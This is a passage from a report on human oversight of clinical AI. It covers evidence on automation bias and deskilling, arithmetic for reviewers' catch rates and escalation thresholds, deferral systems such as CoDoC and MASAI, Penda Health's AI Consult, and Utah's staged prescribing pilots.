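Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, because a clinician who can see why the system gave its answer may notice when the reason is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). Hospital clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure with help from AI models. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example towards pneumonia in older patients. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

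In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 physicians who received AI dosing advice in a sepsis simulation. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation and hardly any to the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Physicians' ratings of each explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they looked at it, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown a hospital whether they used the explanations. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and physicians seem to have rejected them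 on sight, which would not work for a dose that was only slightly wrong.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a heat map to explain the model's output raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. Explanations may still help developers find faults, but so far there is little evidence that they raise the catch rate at the bedside.

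### The arithmetic of the cost

Let u be the clinician's unaided sensitivity, s the system's sensitivity, and r her catch rate on the cases that the system misses. Suppose she accepts every positive result. Then the system's positives contribute s, and she adds a share r of the rest:

team sensitivity = s + (1 − s)r

The team does worse than she would alone when this is less than u, which happens when

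s < (u − r) / (1 − r)

If clinicians catch 80% of cases unaided (u) and 30% of the cases the system misses (r), the system needs a sensitivity of about 71% for the team to match unaided clinicians. With a system at 65%, the team would catch 75.5% of cases, so the hospital would find more disease by switching the system off.

At s = 90% the team finds 93%. If the clinician checked as carefully as before, she would find 80% of the 10% that the system misses, and the team would find 98%. Take 1,000 patients with the disease. The system flags 900, including 180 whom she would have missed. Of the 100 it misses, she would have found 80 without it, and now she finds 30. The hospital therefore gains 180 diagnoses and loses 50, so the total rises by 130. A report on the total alone would look like a success, but false reassurance has still left 50 patients without a diagnosis they would otherwise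 have had.

The table keeps u at 80% and varies the catch rate.

| Catch rate on the system's misses | System sensitivity below which the team does worse than the clinician alone | Team sensitivity if the system finds 60% | Team sensitivity if the system finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 30% | 71% | 72% | 93% |
| 60% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 80% | 0% | 92% | 98% |

The catch rate matters most when the system is weak. With a strong system, it changes the total by only a few points, so a hospital could easily overlook a very poor catch rate. Even a high catch rate may not be enough when clinicians are excellent on their own. If the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment found 97% of all cancers unaided and caught 67% of the program's misses, the program would need a sensitivity of about 92% to avoid making them worse.

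The formula uses one value of u for all patients, but systems and people tend to miss the same difficult cases. If the clinician would have found only 46% of the system's misses, as in the Alberdi experiment, even fully independent checking would bring the team to only 94.6% at s = 90%. The hospital should therefore measure unaided performance on the cases the system misses, and multiply the difference between that figure and r by the number of misses.

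It also treats r, the catch rate, as fixed. But r may fall as a system improves, because people who see fewer errors look less carefully for them. An update that raised s from 90% to 92% would gain nothing if r fell from 30% to 10%. Retraining can also lower r by changing which cases the system misses, so the hospital has to measure r again after a major update.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

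The formula also leaves out false positives. In Bernstein's experiment, every 100 false alarms led to about 29 to 35 needless CT scans beyond those the radiologists would have ordered anyway. A team that reaches high sensitivity by accepting false alarms can still harm patients through radiation, unnecessary procedures and staff time taken from other patients.

People who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones with little thought, a problem called alert fatigue. Some people dislike the alerts themselves. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some endoscopists found the sound signal of polyp-detection software disturbing, and that false markings on the screen could be exhausting.

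Alert fatigue breaks the assumption that the clinician accepts every positive. If she accepts only a share a of the system's correct positives, and doesn't find the disease independently in the ones she rejects, the formula becomes

team sensitivity = sa + (1 − s)r

If the software detects 90% of cases (s) and the radiologist catches 30% of those it misses (r), she adds three percentage points to the detection rate. But a tired radiologist could easily dismiss more than one in 30 of the software's correct alerts, and the team would then find less disease than the software alone.

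The balance also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 dosing recommendations are unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the sepsis simulation. They would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones, so only about 3% of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose. Some of the other overrides might be harmless, since nobody knows the best dose for most patients with sepsis. But a manager who saw 295 overrides and eight real errors might well press the doctors to override less.

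### Loss of skill

Overseers can also become worse at a task if they rarely do it unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of this at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when staff were still getting used to it.

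The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

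The study's weak point is its comparison across time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed before and after, that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomised, and that the study does not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Hurried inspections in the later period could produce the same drop.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the effect prospectively in Norway, with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The only statistically clear change was the inexperienced group's rise while using the software.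 Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

The two trials can both be right. The endoscopists in Poland were still using the software on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss. For experienced endoscopists, the interval for the change from before to after includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. On this evidence, loss of skill from using AI is a plausible risk that a hospital should monitor, but it is not established.

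A clinician's loss of skill would be hard to notice from team results. In an invented case, her unaided sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and the share of the system's misses she catches falls from 30% to 20%. If the system still finds 90% of disease, the team's sensitivity drops only from 93% to 92%. But when the system is off, patients depend on someone who finds 70% of disease rather than 80%. A hospital using her new figures would also set the system's break-even sensitivity at 62.5% instead of 71%, so a weaker system would look acceptable because it had made her worse. The unaided figure should therefore come from before the system arrived, or from staff who have not used it.

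### How to measure the catch rate

A hospital cannot calculate the share of errors its overseers catch from its override log alone, because the log omits errors that nobody noticed. It has to plant errors in cases where it knows the correct answer, or search for real errors that everyone missed.

To plant errors, the hospital takes archived cases with confirmed diagnoses and gives some of them the kind of wrong output the current version produces. It mixes these with correctly labelled cases and counts how many errors the readers correct. Readers also need to see the same cases without any output, with enough time between the two readings to forget them. For example, in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms without AI and then with it six weeks later.

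Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share that readers correct. If they correct 15, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. With u at 80%, the break-even sensitivity could be anywhere from 64% to 76%. Fifty errors among twelve radiologists are also far too few to rank individuals, and staff who expected to be ranked would have good reason to try to spot the test cases.

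Planted errors are also usually too common. A third of the recommendations in the sepsis simulation were unsafe, as were half of those given to one group in the Pakistani trial. People who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward. But at a realistic rate of one error in 100 cases, collecting 50 errors takes 5,000 readings. A hospital could keep the rate low by adding a few test cases to the worklist each week for a year, though the system may change in that time.

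Blind re-reading uses real errors instead. Suppose the head-CT tool gives low scores to 10,000 scans in a year, and radiologists find bleeds in 60 of them. A second radiologist re-reads a random 1,000 of the other 9,940 without seeing the tool's score or the first report, and confirms four more bleeds. That suggests about 40 missed bleeds in total and a catch rate of about 60%. Because four is a small count, the true number of missed bleeds could plausibly be as low as 11 or as high as 102, which puts the catch rate between 37% and 85%.

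Re-reading also requires a third reader or a later scan to settle disagreements between radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* reports that radiologists disagree on 1% to 3% of chest X-rays in an ordinary mix of patients. At that rate, 1,000 re-readings would produce 10 to 30 disagreements. Any bleed that both radiologists miss goes uncounted, which makes the catch rate look too high.

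Hospitals could adapt the Polish arrangement to measure unaided performance in live care. If a hospital turns the software off on randomly chosen days, it can compare how clinicians perform with and without it on similar patients, and see whether their unaided work is declining. This is defensible while it is unclear whether the software helps. Once it clearly does, patients seen on days when it is off would receive worse care.

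Planting errors in the live record of a real patient is much harder to justify. If a hospital gave false normal scores to 100 scans with real bleeds, and its radiologists behaved as in the 80% and 30% example, they would miss 70 bleeds, including 50 they would have found without the tool. An informed colleague could hold each report and correct it before anyone acted on it, but even a short delay can harm a patient with a bleed. False alarms can also cause harm if they lead to a scan or a drug. Archived cases avoid most of this risk, as long as they cannot enter a real patient's record or delay urgent work.

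Staff have interests in this too. Bernstein and colleagues deceived their radiologists with an ethics board's approval and told them the truth afterwards. For routine testing, a hospital could tell staff in advance that some cases are tests, without saying which ones, and agree not to use the results for discipline. The warning may make staff more careful, so the measured catch rate would be somewhat too high. That seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving people every week, and the extra care might even be useful if it extends to real cases.

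### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies fail in two ways. People are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. Relying on that checking anyway gives legitimacy to flawed algorithms, because an agency can defend a questionable system by pointing to the official who reviews it, and can blame that official when the system fails. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an institution should have to justify the use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

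Green wrote about government decisions, but a hospital does the same thing when it installs a weak tool because "a doctor always checks." Medicine often has better ways than government does to find out who was right, and the sepsis doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses. Removing the reviewer could also make matters worse, since even a 30% catch rate saves 30 of every 100 patients whom the system misses. These points support keeping reviewers, but they don't answer Green's main objection, because nobody can cite a reviewer to justify approving a system without knowing how much she catches.

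Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled experiments from many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as in diagnosis. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

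A 2024 medical trial fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians who had the model apparently ignored much of its good advice.

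This does not mean hospitals should remove the physicians. Written cases give the model a tidy summary, but on a ward somebody has to examine the patient to get that information. An average score also weights small and fatal errors equally. The sepsis doctors who rejected 29% of safe advice would lose points on such a score, though their caution may have helped them stop the extreme doses.

The meta-analysis undermines the assumption that adding a person always adds safety. A hospital can allow for this in its quality guarantee by assuming a catch rate of zero until it has measured the actual rate, so that the system has to meet the bound without help. It can then use the lower end of the interval, which would be 18% for the 15 errors caught out of 50.

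## Deciding which cases a person must see

Once a hospital knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can work out which cases are worth reviewing. A case threshold is a compromise between checking every output, which mostly finds nothing, and checking none, which lets every error reach a patient.

### The escalation rule

Four quantities determine whether a review is worth its cost:

- q, the probability that the system's output for this case is wrong
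- H, the harm if a wrong output reaches the patient
- c, the cost of one review, which is mostly staff time
- r, the reviewer's catch rate

Without a review, the expected harm is qH. A review removes a share r of that harm and costs c. The hospital should therefore escalate the case when rqH is greater than c, which means when

q > c / (rH)

The harm from an error and the burden of a review have to be measured in the same unit. Suppose a hospital would do up to 50 reviews to prevent one typical error. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they see, a person should review any case whose probability of error is above 1/(0.6 × 50), or 3.3%. If they catch only 30%, the threshold rises to 6.7%.

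Weaker reviewers should see fewer cases because each of their reviews prevents less harm. For example, a case with a 5% chance of error might have an expected harm of 2.5 units, and the time needed to review it might prevent 1 unit of harm elsewhere. The better reviewer would remove 1.5 units, so she should review the case. The weaker one would remove only 0.75, so her time would do more good elsewhere, although skipping her review doesn't make this patient any safer.

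The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented outputs, of which 25 are wrong.

| Chance that the output is wrong | Cases | Expected errors | Net gain per review, catch rate 60% | Net gain per review, catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 3 | −0.85 | −0.93 |
| 2.5% | 200 | 5 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | +5.00 | +2.00 |

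With the better reviewers, the hospital escalates the 200 cases in the last three rows. The reviewers catch about 10 of the 17 errors in those cases, so about 15 of the 25 errors reach patients. With the weaker reviewers, the hospital escalates only 80 cases, and about 22 errors reach patients. A manager who saw only the shorter queue might mistake it for an improvement. The rule shows a hospital how to use the reviewers it has, but if 22 errors are too many, the hospital needs better reviewers or a narrower use for the system.

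A hospital should use its best estimate of the catch rate, r, to set the escalation threshold, and the lower end of the interval to report how much harm may remain. The lower end, such as the 18% in the earlier example, is a cautious choice for a quality guarantee, but in the escalation rule it raises the threshold to 11% and removes most of the reviews.

The rule also assumes that a review never makes a correct output worse. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of correct outputs, and each change does harm h, the threshold becomes (c + fh)/(rH + fh). The doctors in the sepsis simulation said they would stop 29% of safe recommendations. At that rate, if each needless stop did 2 units of harm, the 3.3% threshold would rise to 5.2%.

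### Chow's rule and net benefit

In 1970, C. K. Chow concluded that a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input when the probability of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. In this section's notation that threshold is c/H, or 2% in the example, which is the escalation rule with a perfect reviewer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that work in this tradition ignores the accuracy of the human expert who takes over. A hospital that applied Chow's 2% threshold with reviewers who catch 60% of errors would also escalate the 200 cases in the second row, at a net loss.

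Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin reached a closely related result in 2006, when they introduced a way to judge whether a prediction model is worth using. The method starts from a threshold probability, p, which *Decision curve analysis* defines as the lowest predicted probability at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. The model's net benefit at that threshold is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

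For escalation, TP (true positives) is the number of escalated cases in which the system was wrong, FP (false positives) is the number in which it was right, and n is the total number of cases. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the weight of a needless review relative to a useful one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives this weight as the loss from a false positive divided by the profit from a true positive. A needless review loses c, and a review of a wrong output gains rH − c on average. The ratio c/(rH − c) equals p/(1 − p) exactly when p is c/(rH), so both methods give the same threshold.

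| Catch rate | Cases reviewed | Errors that reach patients | Harm plus review cost | Net benefit per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 25.0 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 60% | 200 (the rule) | 14.8 | 940 | 10.7 |
| 60% | All 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,500 | −8.6 |
| 30% | 80 (the rule) | 21.7 | 1,165 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 200 | 19.9 | 1,195 | 3.9 |

(The net benefits are comparable only within one catch rate, because the weight changes with r.)

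Reviewing every case prevents the most errors, but at these values it creates a greater total burden than reviewing nothing. A hospital that finds this conclusion unacceptable probably thinks an error does more than 50 units of harm. To justify reviewing the 600 safest cases when reviewers catch 60% of errors, it would have to consider one error worse than the burden of 333 reviews.

Nobody can measure H directly, so it may be easier to ask staff how many needless reviews they would accept to find one wrong output. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* converts a threshold p to this number with the formula (1 − p)/p, so a threshold of 3.3% corresponds to 29 needless reviews. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* derives a threshold from the relative harm of two errors. In its example, missing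 a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

When staff disagree about the threshold, a range reflects their views more accurately than a single value. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds from 5% to 20%, chosen because they were above the usual rate of bleeding after tonsil surgery (0.8% to 3.5%) but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

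### When there are more cases than reviewers

Selecting more cases than staff have time to review can reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose the rule selects 200 cases but staff can review only 100. If harm and review time are the same for every case, they should review the cases most likely to be wrong, which are all 80 in the last two rows and 20 from the row above. They would catch about 7 errors. If they try to review all 200 in the same time and their catch rate falls to 30%, they would catch about 5.

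When harm and review time vary between cases, staff should rank cases by rqH/c, the expected harm prevented per unit of review time. A 5% chance of missing a large bleed then ranks above a 10% chance of mislabelling a harmless cyst.

The hospital should also state the risk that remains, and where it comes from. For the 100-review queue, a statement might read:

We expect about 18 errors per 1,000 outputs to reach patients. About 8 are in cases below the threshold, 5 are in cases above it that nobody has time to review, and 5 are in cases that a reviewer checks and passes. This assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they check. If they actually catch 40%, the total is about 20.

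Another 100 reviews would catch about three of the five errors in the unreviewed cases, a figure the department can use to argue for more staff. More staff would not help with the eight errors below the threshold, which need a different remedy because the system rates those cases as safe.

Developers often report only the share of errors that their referral rule captures. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) describe a retinopathy system that referred uncertain results to experts and captured 75% of its misclassified cases. They note that this figure has little clinical meaning without the number of referrals, the consequences of missed disease and the specialists' capacity. The number of referrals matters because referring a random 75% of patients would, on average, capture the same share of errors.

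### Calibration, and how learning can undo it

The rule works only if q is calibrated, which means that about 5 in 100 outputs with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong. Chakraborty's simulation showed that a system can rank cases well without being calibrated. Good ranking is enough to fill a fixed number of review slots, but a threshold such as 3.3% requires accurate probabilities.

Most tools report the probability of disease, so the hospital has to convert it to q, the probability that the tool's call is wrong. If the head-CT tool gives a 4% probability of a bleed and calls the scan clear, q is 4%. If it gives 90% and calls a bleed, q is 10%. The two calls also need different thresholds because a missed bleed does more harm than a false flag. If a missed bleed counts as 50 units of harm, a false flag counts as 5 and the catch rate is 60%, the thresholds for q are 3.3% for clear results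 and 33% for flagged ones.

Learning can change the model's reported probabilities while the threshold stays the same. Suppose a retrained model is as accurate as before but more confident, and reports a 3% chance of error for the 120 cases whose true chance is still 5%. Those cases now fall below the 3.3% threshold, so the queue shrinks from 200 cases to 80. The number of errors that reach patients rises from about 15 to about 18, but the overall accuracy report would show no change.

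A developer should therefore recalibrate each new version on recent labelled cases before release. The share of cases escalated is a useful early sign of a shift because it needs no labels. In this example it would fall from 20% to 8% overnight. The hospital also has to review a small random sample of cases from below the threshold. Otherwise it collects labels only for escalated cases and can't tell whether the rest are safe.

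### CoDoC: learning when to defer

The escalation rule uses one catch rate for every case, although a radiologist may be very good at some of the cases that are difficult for the software and poor at others. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues developed mainly at Google, estimates this variation from data. It works with a locked diagnostic AI and needs only the AI's score for each case.

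1. The hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' own opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. At each level of the score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right, for patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores, because few past patients have any one score.
3. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.
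4. CoDoC then defers to clinicians at the scores where, with that weight, they do better than the AI.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. With one radiologist as the fallback, CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 72.6%, compared with 62.7% for the radiologist alone and 64.9% for the AI alone. Specificity was 91.8%, slightly below the radiologist's 92.8%. The researchers counted that as non-inferior because their margin was 5 points, which is generous for screening. Compared with the radiologist alone, using CoDoC for 1,000 such women would mean about 1.6 more cancers found and 10 more women recalled needlessly, or about six needless recalls per extra cancer. Many programmes would accept that tradeoff.

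CoDoC did better when it deferred to the usual British process of two readers and an arbitrator. In one configuration, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Dhaka. It improved specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but gave no gain for the two strongest. To see whether a better rule might have helped, they allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and tuned them on the test data itself, which would normally overstate the benefit. Even then, deferral gave almost no gain, because these two systems' scores could not be used to identify cases where radiologists did better. A hospital can run this check before it pays for reviewers.

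When the researchers moved one of the mammography systems to a new US population, its accuracy fell. They retuned the deferral step on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, and the combination again outperformed both the AI alone and the single reader. This suggests that a hospital can partly adapt such a system to its own patients without changing the diagnostic model, though it needs labeled local cases.

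All of this was simulated using old records. The radiologists had given their opinions during their ordinary work, without the AI. A radiologist who knew that CoDoC was sending her only the doubtful scans might read them differently, and if she also saw the AI's result, it could mislead her in the ways described earlier.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence for a score-based threshold comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. A commercial AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, radiologists used standard double reading without AI.

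This is a cautious use of a threshold, because a person still reads every mammogram. A patient whose score is wrongly low loses only the second reading, and is harmed only if the first reader misses a cancer that the second would have found.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

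The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20%. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the point estimate, but the data are also compatible with an 18% rise, or about one additional interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened. The gain in sensitivity makes a rise less plausible, but a programme that adopts the method should state that upper limit as part of the remaining risk.

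Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the method cut screen-reading workload by 44%, about what one would expect if one mammogram in ten went to two readers and the rest to one. The other results can't be attributed to the threshold alone. As The ASCO Post reports, the AI also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists, and the trial did not test the two functions separately.

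### AI Consult: thresholds written in words

Language models make escalation harder because their alerts may not come with a probability. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement by having a language model (GPT-4o) check the clinician. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, make the decisions, and the model reviews their notes in the background. Green means no concern, yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. The threshold therefore determines when the tool interrupts her to make her reconsider her decision.

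*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) explains that Penda set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs had to trigger a red alert. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, but acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed that threshold. The design lets Penda swap in another model easily, but a new model may apply the same instructions more or less strictly, so a swap can move the threshold even when the instructions stay the same.

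Independent physicians then judged the clinicians' decisions in a sample of visits. The table shows how often they found an error, by the final colour for that part of the visit. It includes visits where the tool ran without showing the clinician any alerts.

| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
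| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The colours put cases in the right order for diagnosis and treatment but carried no information for tests. Even among green treatment plans, a third contained an error, so clinicians should not take green as approval. If a further review caught 60% of those errors, skipping it would make sense only if preventing an average error were not worth five reviews. Many of the errors may be that minor, since the physicians' error category included omissions such as missing patient education. The percentages are rough because the physicians agreed with each other only modestly.

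An alert protects a patient only if someone acts on it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an alert still red. At first the share was 35% to 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main study period. Their median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and the extra time is part of the review cost c. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

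*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda for 14 days to test whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. A co-author told Michigan Public (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. Ratings of notes, blinded or not, are much easier to collect than outcomes, and most of the evidence for AI Consult so far comes from such ratings.

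The trial also provides rare data on what happens after an alert. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the model's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If only full compliance counts as a catch, r is about 20% and the illustrative threshold would be about 10%. If partial compliance also counts, r is about 77% and the threshold would be 2.6%. A hospital has to decide what counts as a catch before it puts a catch rate into the rule.

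### When a hard rule is better than a score

Some cases should go to a person whatever the score. A hard rule escalates a case whenever a specified fact is present, such as pregnancy in a patient about to receive a drug that could harm the fetus, a report of suicidal thoughts, or a dose above a fixed limit.

The escalation formula shows why. If an error does 5,000 units of harm and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the threshold is 1 in 3,000. By the rule of three, a hospital would need about 9,000 error-free cases of that kind to show that the system's error rate was below the threshold. Few clinics see that many pregnant patients who might receive a particular drug. When nobody can verify that the error rate is that low, it is simpler to review every case.

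In one example from Penda's safety reports, a clinician prescribed a drug that patients should not take in the first trimester of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer alternative. A rule that checked the prescription against the recorded pregnancy could have blocked the prescription. If the rule ran outside the model, retraining the model could not have weakened it.

Penda had used fixed rules before. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for some common conditions into its record system, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was also under way. But Korom and colleagues found the rules too narrow for the variety of patients clinicians saw. Fixed rules suit a short list of dangers that clinicians can specify in advance, and a long list would bring back alert fatigue.

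Rules that require human review depend on what is in the record. A pregnancy rule does nothing if nobody has asked whether the patient is pregnant, so a missing answer should trigger the rule as well. A dose limit is the easiest rule to apply, because the software can calculate the dose exactly and block it until someone approves it. Suicidality is the hardest, because if it appears only in free text, the software needs a language model to detect it, and the hospital is again relying on a model's score. A standard question with a recorded answer avoids some of that problem, but the clinician should still be able to escalate a patient who answers "no" and seems to be in danger.

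## Deciding when the system may act before a person has checked

Setting a case threshold means assuming that the outputs below it can go ahead without a person checking them first. A gate is a test of that assumption, which the system must pass before anyone reduces human checking. Utah provided an unusually public example in 2026, when it let software renew prescriptions and later write new ones.

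Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* covers five clinical pilots. Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance drugs, and August AI refills long-term medicines for stable adults. Nolla Health's app goes further by diagnosing mild to moderate acne and issuing first prescriptions for creams and gels. Expect Fitness plans exercises for pelvic floor problems. No prescribing pilot may handle controlled substances.

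### Three phases of checking

A patient who asks Doctronic for a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software also checks a national record of prescriptions. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or send the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

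The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. Human checking decreases in three phases:

1. **Approval before dispatch.** A physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so an error she notices never reaches the patient.
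2. **Review afterwards.** The software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews all of them later. She can still find every error, but the patient may already be taking the drug.
3. **Random sampling.** A physician reviews 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so nobody rechecks most of them.

The other prescribing pilots follow the same pattern with different numbers. The Utah Department of Commerce has published a summary of Legion's terms, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the same pass marks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives Nolla's pass marks, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the case numbers.

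| Pilot | Approval before dispatch | Review afterwards | Sampling | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | State approval; the signed agreement sets no pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
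| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stop |

A hard stop is a fixed rule triggered by conditions such as pregnancy or being under 18. Under a separate rule in Nolla's pilot, a severe adverse event pauses the software's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review.

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement required review for only 250 patients in total. After launch, the state adopted the rule that Becker's had described, and each medication group now advances to the next stage separately.

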